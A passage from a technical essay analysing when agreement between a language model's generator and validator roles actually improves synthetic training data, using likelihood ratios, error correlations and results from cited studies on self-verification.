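This correction suits a user who wants to know how often the verdicts are right, but it can undervalue a validator used as a filter. In style transfer, 89.2% of Alpaca-30B's rewrites were good. A validator that correctly judges 75.4% of good rewrites and 75.4% of bad ones is less accurate overall than one that accepts everything. But its acceptance triples the odds that a rewrite is good, and 96% of the rewrites it accepts are good. As with the near-perfect generator, about three quarters of the rewrites it rejects are also good.

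A validator's accuracy also depends on its threshold for answering yes. Rodriguez and colleagues asked the open model Gemma-2-9B whether responses followed every instruction in a prompt, and told it to answer no when in doubt. Its answers were right 59.7% of the time. But its AUROC, the chance that it scored a random correct response above a random incorrect one, was 78.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The model could distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones better than its yes-or-no answers showed.

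The generator's apparent strength also depends on how its responses are scored. On the same task, the probabilities that Gemma-2-9B gave to responses as a generator had an AUROC of only 57.5%, much lower than the validator's. This was partly because short, generic responses are more probable whether or not they are right. After a correction for how common a response is, the generator's AUROC rose to about 80%, level with the validator's.

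### Comparing prior odds with the likelihood ratio

A better comparison uses the two factors in the acceptance formula, which are the generator's prior odds, *g*/(1 − *g*), and the validator's likelihood ratio. If one factor is large and the other is close to 1, the kept answers are about as good as the stronger role alone would produce. If both are well above 1, the roles complement each other. If the prior odds are below 1, the generator is usually wrong and the validator has to compensate.

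The next table applies this to Alpaca-30B's starting accuracies, assuming that the validator recognizes correct and wrong answers equally well and is as accurate on Alpaca's own answers as it was in testing.

| Task | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Implied accuracy of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.0 | 2.9 | 85% |
| Plan arithmetic | 0.8 | 32 | 96% |
| Prompt prioritization | 0.7 | 4.5 | 76% |
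| Question answering | 2.0 | 1.9 | 79% |
| Style transfer | 8.3 | 3.1 | 96% |
| Harmful questions | 3.1 | 6.0 | 95% |

The two roles look complementary on arithmetic and harmful questions, as Li and colleagues say, but in plan arithmetic nearly all the information in agreement comes from the validator. Plan arithmetic also allows a rough check on the assumptions. If the generator always succeeds when asked for a wrong total, which is an easy task, the starting accuracies imply that the two roles agree on 71% of examples. Li and colleagues measured 71.2%.

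The assumptions behind the table fail for question answering, which appears complementary there. The validator accepted 80% of the generator's trivia answers, although only 66% were correct by the exact-match score. Even if it accepted every correct answer, it must also have accepted about 40% of the wrong ones, which limits the likelihood ratio to 2.5. If it accepted 90% of the correct answers, it accepted 60% of the wrong ones, and the ratio was only 1.5. The generator may therefore have been the stronger role in trivia, as Li and colleagues' argument requires. But the validator was not necessarily bad at trivia in general. It may have missed this generator's mistakes because it shared them.

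The validator can also be much the stronger role in newer models. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time, so its prior odds were 1. As a validator, it accepted 80% of correct scores and 12% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 6.7. If these rates held for its own answers, filtering would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%, entirely because of the validator. They probably would not hold, because Davidson and colleagues made the wrong scores by randomly changing real ones by up to ten points, and the model's own mistakes are likely to seem more plausible to it.

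Validators with similar average accuracy can have different likelihood ratios. Across stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83% accuracy as a validator and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash averaged 82%. But Pro accepted 17% of wrong statements, for a ratio of about 4.8, while Flash accepted 25%, for a ratio of about 3.6. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the comparison, accepted 49% of correct statements and 71% of wrong ones, so its ratio was below 1 and its acceptance would be evidence against an answer.

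Neither factor is a fixed property of a role. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that validators recognize correct answers more reliably on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers shows no clear relationship to difficulty. It also finds that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. A better generator therefore raises the prior odds but can lower the same validator's likelihood ratio, so researchers must measure *t* and *f* for each pair of generator and validator.

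### Does the weaker role catch up?

If the stronger role teaches the weaker one, the gap between them should shrink during training. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this idea into equations. They measure quality by uncertainty, which is low when the model gives its answer a high probability. Let *U*<sub>G</sub> be the average uncertainty of the model's single answers, and *U*<sub>V</sub> that of the answers it selects after generating several and scoring them. Both fall as training proceeds:

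d*U*<sub>G</sub>/d*t* = −α*E*  and  d*U*<sub>V</sub>/d*t* = −β*E*.

Here *t* is training time, *E* grows with the gap *U*<sub>G</sub> − *U*<sub>V</sub>, and α is larger than β, so the generator improves faster. As the generator catches up, *E* shrinks and progress levels off. If β is zero, the selected answers never improve, and the generator approaches their initial level. This is the strict form of Li and colleagues' claim, in which only the weaker role gains. If β is above zero, both improve, and a larger initial gap leads to a better final generator.

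Sun and colleagues' training runs followed the predicted curves, and the selected answers stayed ahead of the single answers throughout. But their selection rule nearly guarantees that lead, because it discards answers with low scores and then picks the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty. A model can also become more certain of wrong answers, so the curves alone do not show that accuracy improved.

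Rodriguez and colleagues provide a more direct test because they measured both roles by AUROC, on which guessing scores 50% for either. They trained newer open models on instruction following, Python programming and category membership (such as whether a lamp is furniture), in six combinations of model and task. Their version of the agreement filter keeps a candidate answer if the generator's and validator's scores for it are both above average or both below. In five combinations, the validator started 13 to 22 points ahead and the generator improved by between half a point and 27 points. The validators changed little on instruction following and improved by about three points on programming.

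In the sixth combination, Gemma-2-9B on instruction following, the two roles started with nearly equal AUROCs, 78.2% and 78.4%. The generator's fell to 58.7%, while the validator's hardly changed. The results therefore broadly match the prediction that the weaker role gains most when the gap is large. They don't show that the filter caused the gains, because a control trained on labeled examples without the agreement filter produced a better generator in all six combinations.

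## The case that agreement reports shared mistakes and common answers

A generator and a validator can agree even when the check adds no evidence about whether the answer is correct. Both may make the same factual error, such as giving a wrong first name for Bruce Willis. On a very easy question, almost any two attempts will match. A model may also favor an answer because it is a common phrase, whether or not it fits the question.

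On this view, the filter keeps mistakes that both the generator and the validator make. Agreeing examples could still be more accurate than disagreeing ones, but part of that difference would come from which questions and phrases the filter keeps.

### Adding shared errors to the two-judge formula

The earlier formula for two judges with accuracies *a* and *b* assumed that their errors were independent. To drop that assumption, let *c* be the covariance of their errors, which is the probability that both are wrong minus (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), its value under independence. Each judge's accuracy is fixed, so if the judges are wrong together more often, they must also be right together more often, by the same amount. They are both right with probability *ab* + *c* and both wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *c*, so

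accuracy when they agree = (*ab* + *c*) / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + 2*c*).

Dividing *c* by √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)) gives the error correlation, which is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that always err together. For two judges with 70% accuracy, the results are:

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 (the minimum) | 40% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
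| 0 | 49% | 9% | 58% | 84.5% |
| 0.5 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 79% | 75.3% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The judges are equally accurate in every row, but the more often they agree, the less their agreement shows. If *A* is the agreement rate, the formula simplifies to

accuracy when they agree = ½ + (*a* + *b* − 1)/(2*A*).

For two better-than-chance judges of fixed accuracy, a higher agreement rate therefore always means a less accurate agreeing set.

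A rise in agreement can mean that the judges have become more accurate or only that they have become more alike. Suppose training raises agreement from 58% to 79%. If the judges still err independently, each has improved from 70% to 88% accuracy, and 98% of the answers they agree on are correct. If they have only become more alike, each is still 70% accurate, and the share of agreed answers that are correct has fallen from 84.5% to 75.3%. Telling these cases apart requires an answer key, because the agreement rate is the same in both.

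Shared errors can also make filtering harmful when the generator is more accurate than the validator. If a generator has 80% accuracy, a validator has 60%, and their errors are independent, the answers they agree on are 86% correct. With an error correlation of 0.5, only 76.5% are correct, which is worse than the 80% without a filter. The validator is better than chance on the questions as a whole, but not at catching this generator's mistakes. It accepts 89% of the generator's wrong answers but only 72% of its correct ones, and 91% of the answers that the filter discards are correct.

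Taken at face value, Alpaca-30B's trivia scores and agreement rate imply an error correlation of about 0.55 and an agreeing set that is 70% correct, compared with 79% if the errors were independent. The estimate is rough because Li and colleagues tested the validator on wrong answers from another model.

Other researchers have measured shared errors directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 even among nine different models. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language models, and all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models on medical cases and found that the more self-consistent ones repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Within a single model, however, consistency did not predict which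 concepts would cause mistakes.

### Easy questions

The generator and validator can be wrong on the same questions without sharing any false belief, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each role is right on 95% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each half.

| | Accuracy before filtering | Share kept | Accuracy after filtering |
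|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 95% | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| Hard half | 55% | 50.5% | 59.9% |
| All questions | 75% | 70.5% | 85.5% |

Filtering raises accuracy by 10.5 points, but it also changes the mix of questions. Easy questions make up 64% of the kept set, up from 50% before filtering. A random sample with that easier mix would be 80.7% correct, so about 5.7 points of the gain come from the mix. The other 4.8 points come from better answers to questions of the same difficulty. Nearly all remaining errors are on hard questions, where two in five of the kept answers are wrong.

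Software engineers encountered the same problem in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a method in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run in parallel, and the majority's output counts as correct. The method assumes that programs developed independently will also fail independently.

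Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this assumption fails whenever some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. Two versions chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

Pr(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

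The first term is the result under independence, and the second is the excess caused by differences in difficulty. Failures are independent across the whole set only if every input that can occur is equally hard. In the example above, θ is 5% on easy questions and 45% on hard ones, so its average is 25% and its variance is 0.04. If the two roles failed independently across the whole set, both would be wrong on 6.25% of questions. Both are actually wrong on 10.25%, because their failures are independent only within each question.

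The result depends on both versions finding the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams build by different methods, and found that these can in theory fail together less often than versions that fail independently. Suppose the questions that are easy for the generator are hard for the validator, and vice versa. Each role is still right 75% of the time, but they now agree on only 54.5% of questions and are right on 96% of those. The filter also keeps equal numbers of the two kinds of question. This is the best case for Li and colleagues' idea of complementary strengths, but the agreement rate is again lower.

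Difficulty may explain only a small part of the errors that models share. Kohli compared the nine models' majority vote with a simulation in which they erred independently at each level of difficulty. He measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed. The real vote was 22 points less accurate than independent voting, and differences in difficulty explained only 7% of that shortfall, or 14% when difficulty was divided into finer levels. However, questions that people disagree on are not necessarily hard for models.

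Losing hard questions matters because a model may learn little from questions it already answers correctly. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* reports an experiment that varied how many tests, from one to four, a program had to pass to enter the training data. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the trained model's average score on coding problems by three points, but requiring more than two lowered it. The stricter rules had removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems.

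A second comparison varied the difficulty of the problems. Models that trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored six points higher on average than models that trained on 20% hard and 40% easy problems, although both sets used a looser test requirement. The filter in these experiments was a set of tests written by a model, not a model's verdict on its own answer. Some of the programs it removed may also have been correct but failed faulty tests.

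*Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that filtering for correctness removed many challenging examples, because harder examples contained more errors. The developers therefore let the model run its code and correct its mistakes, which kept more of the hard examples in the data.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a method with two filters. The first keeps a generated question only if the model reaches the proposed answer from both the original wording and a paraphrase. The second draws several answers from the model being trained and discards the question if they agree well enough to show that the model already solves it. Agreement thus counts in favor of an example in the first filter and against it in the second.

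### Common phrases

How common a phrase is can also distort the comparison between generator and validator. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same condition, but when a model generates an answer, the two names share a total probability of 1, and the more common one gets most of it. A validator judges each answer separately, so it can give both a probability close to 1.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that competition for probability between different wordings of the same answer can change which answer appears best. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "Canada" a lower probability than "USA" but a higher one than "U.S. of A."

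This affects filters that compare scores with an average, such as Rodriguez and colleagues'. "Myocardial infarction" could easily score below average as a generated answer and above average when checked, so the filter would discard it even though it is right. A common but wrong answer, such as "stroke", would pass if the validator also accepted it. Li and colleagues' filter doesn't use these scores, but it seldom receives rare right answers, so the kept data will still favor common phrases.

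Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short, generic lead-in. To score "it was 3 a.m." as a continuation of "The bar closed because", they divide by its probability after "because" alone. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on a common-sense test from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it on a set of easy science questions from 73.5% to 63.3%.

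Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that the correction generally hurt models that did better when the prompt listed the answer options. They also point out that the correction gives an artificially low score to any answer that fits many questions, even when it is right, because such an answer is likely without the question too.

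### Correlation over many candidate answers

In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues compute two log-odds for each candidate answer:

- generator score = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the answer's first token after the question;
- validator score = log(Pr("Yes")/Pr("No")), when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct.

Their measure is the Pearson correlation between the two scores over all questions and candidates. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The wide range of candidates matters when a model has to judge text from other sources.

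If both roles are accurate, their scores will correlate highly simply because both score right answers above wrong ones. The team therefore also measures the correlation among right answers only and among wrong answers only. When Gemma-2-2B had to name the category that something belongs to, the correlation was 0.76 overall, but 0.55 among right answers and 0.45 among wrong ones. For finding synonyms, the three figures were 0.58, 0.33 and 0.37.

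The separate correlations show how far the scores depart from conditional independence, under which both would be zero. Rodriguez and colleagues regard a high correlation as desirable, because a model should have the same confidence in an answer in both roles. But for an agreement filter, a high correlation is a warning sign. A correlation of 0.45 among wrong answers means that the wrong answers the generator rates most likely also tend to get the highest scores from the validator. If the correlation were perfect, the validator's score would add no information to the generator's.

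### A theorem relating the two roles

In their follow-up paper, Rodriguez and colleagues ask how the two scores should be related in a model whose answers and judgments follow from the same beliefs. They imagine an agent that is unsure which answers to a question are right. The agent gives a probability to each possible way of marking all the answers right or wrong.

The validator's probability for an answer *y*, written *p*<sub>V</sub>, is the total probability of the lists that mark *y* as right. To generate an answer, the agent draws a list at random according to the lists' probabilities, then picks an answer which that list marks as right or wrong, whichever was requested.

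Let *s*<sub>R</sub> be the average probability that the agent picks *y* when the request is for a right answer and the list marks *y* as right. Let *s*<sub>W</sub> be the corresponding average when the request is for a wrong answer and the list marks *y* as wrong. The overall probabilities of generating *y* under the two requests are then

*p*<sub>R</sub> = *p*<sub>V</sub> × *s*<sub>R</sub>  and  *p*<sub>W</sub> = (1 − *p*<sub>V</sub>) × *s*<sub>W</sub>.

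Provided that *p*<sub>V</sub> is strictly between 0 and 1, dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the theorem:

*p*<sub>V</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>V</sub>) = (*p*<sub>R</sub>/*p*<sub>W</sub>) × (*s*<sub>W</sub>/*s*<sub>R</sub>).

The left side is the validator's odds that *y* is right. The first factor on the right compares how often the generator produces *y* when asked for a right answer with how often it does when asked for a wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues assume the last factor is about 1 and drop it, reasoning that *s*<sub>W</sub> and *s*<sub>R</sub> both mainly reflect how common the phrase is, whether or not the agent believes it is right.

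Suppose the agent is 95% sure that each name for a heart attack is right. Whether asked for a right or a wrong answer, it picks "heart attack" 60% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 3% of the time whenever the list allows it. When asked for a right answer, it therefore produces them with probabilities of 57% and 2.85%. When asked for a wrong answer, it produces them with probabilities of 3% and 0.15%. For each name, the ratio of the right-answer probability to the wrong-answer probability is 19, which matches the validator's odds of 95 to 5, so the difference in how common the names are cancels out.

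The assumption is hard to accept literally. A question usually has only a few right answers and a huge number of wrong ones, so *s*<sub>W</sub> should be much smaller than *s*<sub>R</sub>. Ranking the answers to a single question only requires the last factor to be the same for each answer, but even that may fail, because a model asked for a wrong answer may be more likely to give tempting mistakes such as "stroke" than random ones. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily check the assumption, since they cannot compute the last factor even in simple cases. They also expect *p*<sub>W</sub> to be less reliable than *p*<sub>R</sub>, because developers rarely train models to give wrong answers on request.

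The theorem describes consistency with the agent's beliefs, which may be false. An agent that is 95% sure of a wrong answer satisfies it just as well. If the last factor were 1, anyone could also calculate the validator's verdict from the generator's two probabilities without running the validator.

### Testing the correction before training

Rodriguez and colleagues tested two corrections on models they had not yet trained. One follows the theorem and subtracts the response's log-probability under a prompt that asks for a wrong response. The other is closer to Holtzman and colleagues' method and subtracts the response's log-probability when the prompt contains no question. The tasks were IFEval (following detailed instructions), HumanEval (Python programming) and category membership. The table shows the generator's AUROC in percent and the correlation between its scores and the validator's.

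| Generator score | IFEval: AUROC | Correlation | HumanEval: AUROC | Correlation | Categories: AUROC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 57.5 | 0.163 | 65.7 | 0.341 | 66.9 | 0.315 |
| Corrected without the question | 81.0 | 0.440 | 72.9 | 0.224 | 77.7 | 0.500 |
| Corrected with a wrong-answer request | 64.5 | 0.253 | 71.1 | 0.385 | 81.2 | 0.480 |

The largest improvement was on IFEval, with the correction that omits the question. For one prompt, which asked for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, the uncorrected scores ranked right responses below wrong ones slightly more often than not (AUROC 43.1%). The correction raised the AUROC to 85.3%. Much of the apparent conflict between the generator and validator roles therefore came from how common a response was, and disappeared without any change to the model.

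The improvement to 81.0% is weak evidence for the theorem, though, because it came from the simpler correction. The theorem's correction reached only 64.5% on IFEval and gave the higher AUROC only for categories.

On HumanEval, the correction without the question raised AUROC but lowered the correlation from 0.341 to 0.224, which contradicts the paper's statement that both corrections improve both measures on every task.

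The design of the HumanEval test may explain this. To create programs that were correct but unlikely, the researchers changed the variable names in all the correct solutions to capital letters. The correction raises the score of any unusual-looking program, so it could raise the scores of the correct solutions only because of their capital letters. That would raise the generator's AUROC without bringing its scores closer to the validator's.

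## How much more accurate the agreeing examples are

Researchers can measure how much an agreement filter improves a dataset by checking examples against an answer key or by hand. Some compare the kept examples with the discarded ones, and others compare the kept examples with the full unfiltered set. When the filter helps, the first comparison gives the larger difference.

### Roundtrip consistency

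An early measurement comes from reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a passage. To train such models without paying people to write more questions, Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, generated millions of questions from Wikipedia text in four steps:

1. A model selects a phrase that could be an answer, such as "1903" in a passage about baseball's first modern World Series.
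2. A second model reads the passage and the phrase and writes a question, such as "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. A third model reads the passage and the question, without knowing which phrase the first model chose, and gives its own answer.
4. If the two answers match, the example goes into the training data. If they differ, the researchers discard it.

Each role here has its own model, but all the models started from BERT and were trained on the same human-written questions. The checking model finds its own answer, so a match should be stronger evidence than a validator's "True".

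Alberti and colleagues checked 90 examples by hand. Of the 46 that passed the filter, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that failed. With samples this small, the true difference in accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The filter very probably helped, but it could have helped a little or a lot.

Most of the kept examples (28 of 46) were still wrong. The third model can probably recover the intended phrase from a bad question. If a passage contains only one date, any question that begins with "when" points to it, even if the rest of the question makes no sense.

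The filter kept 2.4 million of 8 million examples from one set of models and 3.2 million of 8 million from another. If the hand-checked examples were typical of both, between 23% and 25% of all the examples were correct before filtering. On that assumption, the kept examples were 14 to 16 percentage points more accurate than the whole set, the likelihood ratio was about 2, and the filter discarded between 38% and 49% of the correct examples.

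### Good questions that the filter discards

In *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020) later confirmed that these losses matter. They ran the filter on 42,472 questions that a model had written for answers chosen by human annotators, and it kept 24,310 (57%). Some of the rest were rightly removed, since a good answer does not guarantee a good question, but they found that the filter also discarded questions with good answers. They reduced the loss by generating two questions for each answer and filtering them separately, which left 47,772 questions.

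They then trained models on the questions and measured exact match, the share of answers that match the reference word for word. With human-chosen answers, filtering raised the score of their own model from 83.4% to 84.0% but lowered the score of BERT-Large, an older public model that needed more data, from 79.0% to 76.5%. When a model also chose the answers, there were many more errors to remove. The filter then kept 41% of the examples and raised the two models' scores by 7.2 and 5.9 points.

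The filter is especially wasteful when the aim is to produce hard questions, because it rejects any question that the checking model cannot answer, even if the intended answer is right. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a generator trained partly on questions that people had written to fool other models. Six models tried to answer each generated question. Requiring all six to find the intended answer kept about 250,000 of 567,000 questions.

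The researchers also tried correcting answers instead of discarding so many questions. They kept a question if at least five of the six models found the intended answer. If fewer did, but at least two models agreed with each other, they replaced the intended answer with the models' choice. This saved about 529,000 questions. On test questions that people had written to fool the model RoBERTa, exact match was 25.2% after training on the unfiltered data, 31.9% with the strict filter and 35.2% with the corrected answers. Correction beat the strict filter on three of the four tests. Many of the discarded examples therefore seem to have paired a useful question with a wrong answer.

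### Arithmetic and trivia

Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of their filtered data on two tasks that have an answer key, comparing the kept responses with all responses.

| Task and model | Measure | All responses | Kept responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Alpaca-30B | Generator accuracy | 66% | 83% |
| | Validator accuracy | 72% | 91% |
| Arithmetic, Alpaca-7B | Generator accuracy | 39.3% | 42.7% |
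| | Validator accuracy | 40.1% | 57.6% |
| Trivia, Alpaca-30B | Generator F1 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Trivia, Alpaca-7B | Generator F1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The 17-point gain for the 30B generator is the paper's best direct evidence that agreement selects correct answers. Filtering for agreement raised the odds of a correct answer from 1.9 to 4.9, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. For the 7B generator, the ratio was only about 1.15, so agreement gave almost no evidence of whether a sum was right. These ratios are rough summaries, since Li and colleagues do not report how often the validator accepted right and wrong sums.

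Filtering hardly changed the quality of the trivia answers. F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose by 0.02 at both model sizes. Treating F1 as a rough measure of accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 for the 30B model. This fits the earlier signs that the generator and validator share mistakes in trivia.

The first version of the paper reported a larger difference for trivia, with exact match 10% higher in the agreeing set than in the disagreeing set. This result and the F1 result can both be true because this one compares the agreeing answers with the disagreeing ones, not with the whole set. Alpaca-30B's two roles disagreed on 20% of trivia questions. If the agreeing answers were 10 points more accurate than the disagreeing ones, they were only 0.2 × 10 = 2 points more accurate than the whole set, in line with the F1 result. This comparison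 is approximate because exact match and F1 are different scores. The 10% could also be a relative difference, in which case the gain over the whole set would be less than 2 points.

### Why the two-judge formula fails at 7B

The formula for two independent judges correctly predicts the arithmetic result for the 30B model but not for the 7B model. For the 30B model, with accuracies of 66% and 72%, it predicts that the answers the judges agree on are 83% correct, which matches the generator's measured accuracy. For the 7B model, with accuracies of 39.3% and 40.1%, it predicts that filtering lowers accuracy to 30%, but the generator's accuracy rose to 42.7%.

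The formula requires both accuracies to refer to the same yes/no question. If they did, the two roles would be either both right or both wrong whenever they agreed, so they would be equally accurate on the kept examples. But on these examples the 30B generator was 83% accurate and the validator 91%, and the 7B figures are 15 points apart. The accuracies must therefore measure different things, and the exact match at 30B is partly a coincidence.

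The validator is more accurate than the generator on the kept examples, probably because the generator's accuracy covers only requests for a right answer, while the validator's also covers requests for a wrong one. When the generator is asked for a wrong sum, the sum it gives is nearly always wrong, so a validator that rejects it is almost certainly correct. These easy cases would raise the validator's accuracy.

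On this reading, and with agreement rates of 63% for the 30B model and 50% for the 7B model, one can work out how often each validator accepted the sums that its generator had tried to get right:

| | Right sums accepted | Wrong sums accepted | Accuracy of kept sums | Accuracy of discarded sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-30B | 84% | 33% | 83% | 32% |
| Alpaca-7B | 81% | 70% | 43% | 29% |

These rates imply that the validators were right on 69% and 38% of all examples before filtering. Li and colleagues report 72% and 40%, so the explanation fits fairly well.

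The two validators accepted correct sums at about the same rate, but the smaller one also accepted most of the wrong ones, including about three quarters of the deliberately wrong sums. That would explain how its accuracy could fall below 50% while its acceptance was still weak evidence that a sum was correct. The kept sums were about 50 percentage points more accurate than the discarded ones at 30B, but only about 13 points at 7B.

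On a separate set of sums, the 7B validator scored 53.9%. With this figure in place of 40.1%, the two-judge formula predicts 43%, very close to the measured 42.7%. The match is again partly luck, because the formula assumes that a validator recognizes right and wrong answers equally well, and this one did not.

### Acceptance rates of newer models

Before the agreement filter existed, researchers were already asking language models to check their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues introduced one such method, P(True), in 2022. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes it as asking the model a follow-up question about whether its proposed answer is correct, then using the probability it gives to "Yes" as its confidence. A developer can choose how high that probability must be to accept an answer. A plain yes or no relies instead on the model's own threshold, which is lenient in many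 models.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) clearly show this leniency in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They asked the open model Gemma 3 27B about 7,200 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. They repeated the test with the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and with a task in which Gemma had to say whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another.

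*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives similar counts for Llama 3.1-based models on 500 competition math problems. The acceptance formula converts all these rates into the accuracy of kept and discarded answers. Every model in the table judges its own answers, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy: all | Accuracy: kept | Accuracy: discarded | Share discarded |
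|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 98 | 68 | 76 | 82 | 16 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trivia | 95 | 50 | 59 | 73 | 12 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B, neutral sentence pairs | 55 | 34 | 59 | 70 | 50 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 90 | 34 | 59 | 79 | 18 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 100 | 87 | 77 | 79 | 0 | 3 |

The kept answers are 2 to 20 points more accurate than the whole set in every row. The likelihood ratios range from about 1.15 for Llama 70B to 2.6 for Llama 8B. On trivia, the ratios are 1.4 for Gemma and 1.9 for Qwen, so these models' checks were only slightly more informative than Alpaca's.

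Llama 70B rejected only 15 answers, all of them wrong, so the answers it kept were 79 points more accurate than those it discarded. But it accepted the other 100 wrong answers, so filtering made the data only two points more accurate. Gemma's check on sentence pairs was too strict. It rejected more than half of the answers, and half of those it rejected were right.

After filtering, the two Llama models' data was equally accurate, although the 70B model started 18 points ahead. The 8B model's check removed about two thirds of its wrong answers, while the 70B model's check removed 13%. The 70B model still had the better result overall because it kept 485 answers instead of 336. Neither check was useful on 30 harder problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The 8B model rejected all 30 of its answers, including the only correct one. The 70B model accepted 25, of which six were correct, so accuracy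 rose only from 23% to 24%.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a stricter validator, with models accepting 75% of their right answers and 24% of their wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 3.1, higher than any in the table. If a generator is right 60% of the time, this check would keep a set that is 82% correct and discard one that is 33% correct. However, the rates combine several rounds of checking and revising, and the models became worse at recognizing right answers in later rounds, so a single check could have a different ratio.

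### Stronger models gain less from checking themselves

The contrast between the two Llama models fits a broader pattern. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured the generation-verification gap, the gain in accuracy from filtering. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own work, and it was no larger for more accurate models. Those models judged more answers correctly overall, but they were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

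Lu and colleagues tested this measure by having 12 models generate answers until a validator accepted one, for up to ten attempts, across all 144 combinations of generator and validator. The measured gain predicted the improvement in final answers well, and more closely with ten attempts than with three.

Models trained to reason at length, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Once a model has corrected the errors it can find, a second check will miss most of those that remain. Counting phrases is a crude way to detect checking, but the explanation is reasonable. It implies that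 filtering can produce a small gain because the generator is good, not only because the validator is poor.

Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, which matches the difference between arithmetic and trivia in Alpaca's data. However, the gains from self-checking were small on all tasks.

### When most answers are wrong

In one of Nie and colleagues' experiments, five models answered 500 very hard exam questions, and 65 of the answers (13%) were right. When the researchers simply asked OpenAI's o3 whether each answer was correct, it accepted 51 of the right answers and 195 of the wrong ones. Of the answers it accepted, 21% were correct, compared with 5.5% of those it rejected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted about 90% of both right and wrong answers, so filtering with it left accuracy at 13%.

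More elaborate checking made the kept answers more accurate but discarded many right ones. In the best system, two models each ran several kinds of check on every answer, and the system rejected any answer that failed a single check. It kept only 40 answers, of which 16 were right. This accuracy of 40% was three times that of the whole set, and the likelihood ratio was about 4.5. But the system discarded 49 of the 65 right answers. Adding more checks did not reliably improve the result. With o3 as the only validator, five rounds produced less accurate data than three and lost more right answers.

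Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, found much better validators for mathematical proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians graded every step. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. Twenty-nine models then judged the solutions. For each model, the paper reports two different averages of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. We can calculate the two accuracies from these averages, but we can't tell which is which.

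GPT-5's two accuracies are 94% and 86%. Its likelihood ratio is either 6.6 or 13, depending on which accuracy is for correct solutions, and both values are well above the others in this section. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracies are 98% and 59%. The 59% is almost certainly the share of incorrect solutions it rejected, since weaker validators in the study tended to miss mistakes. That gives a ratio of about 2.4.

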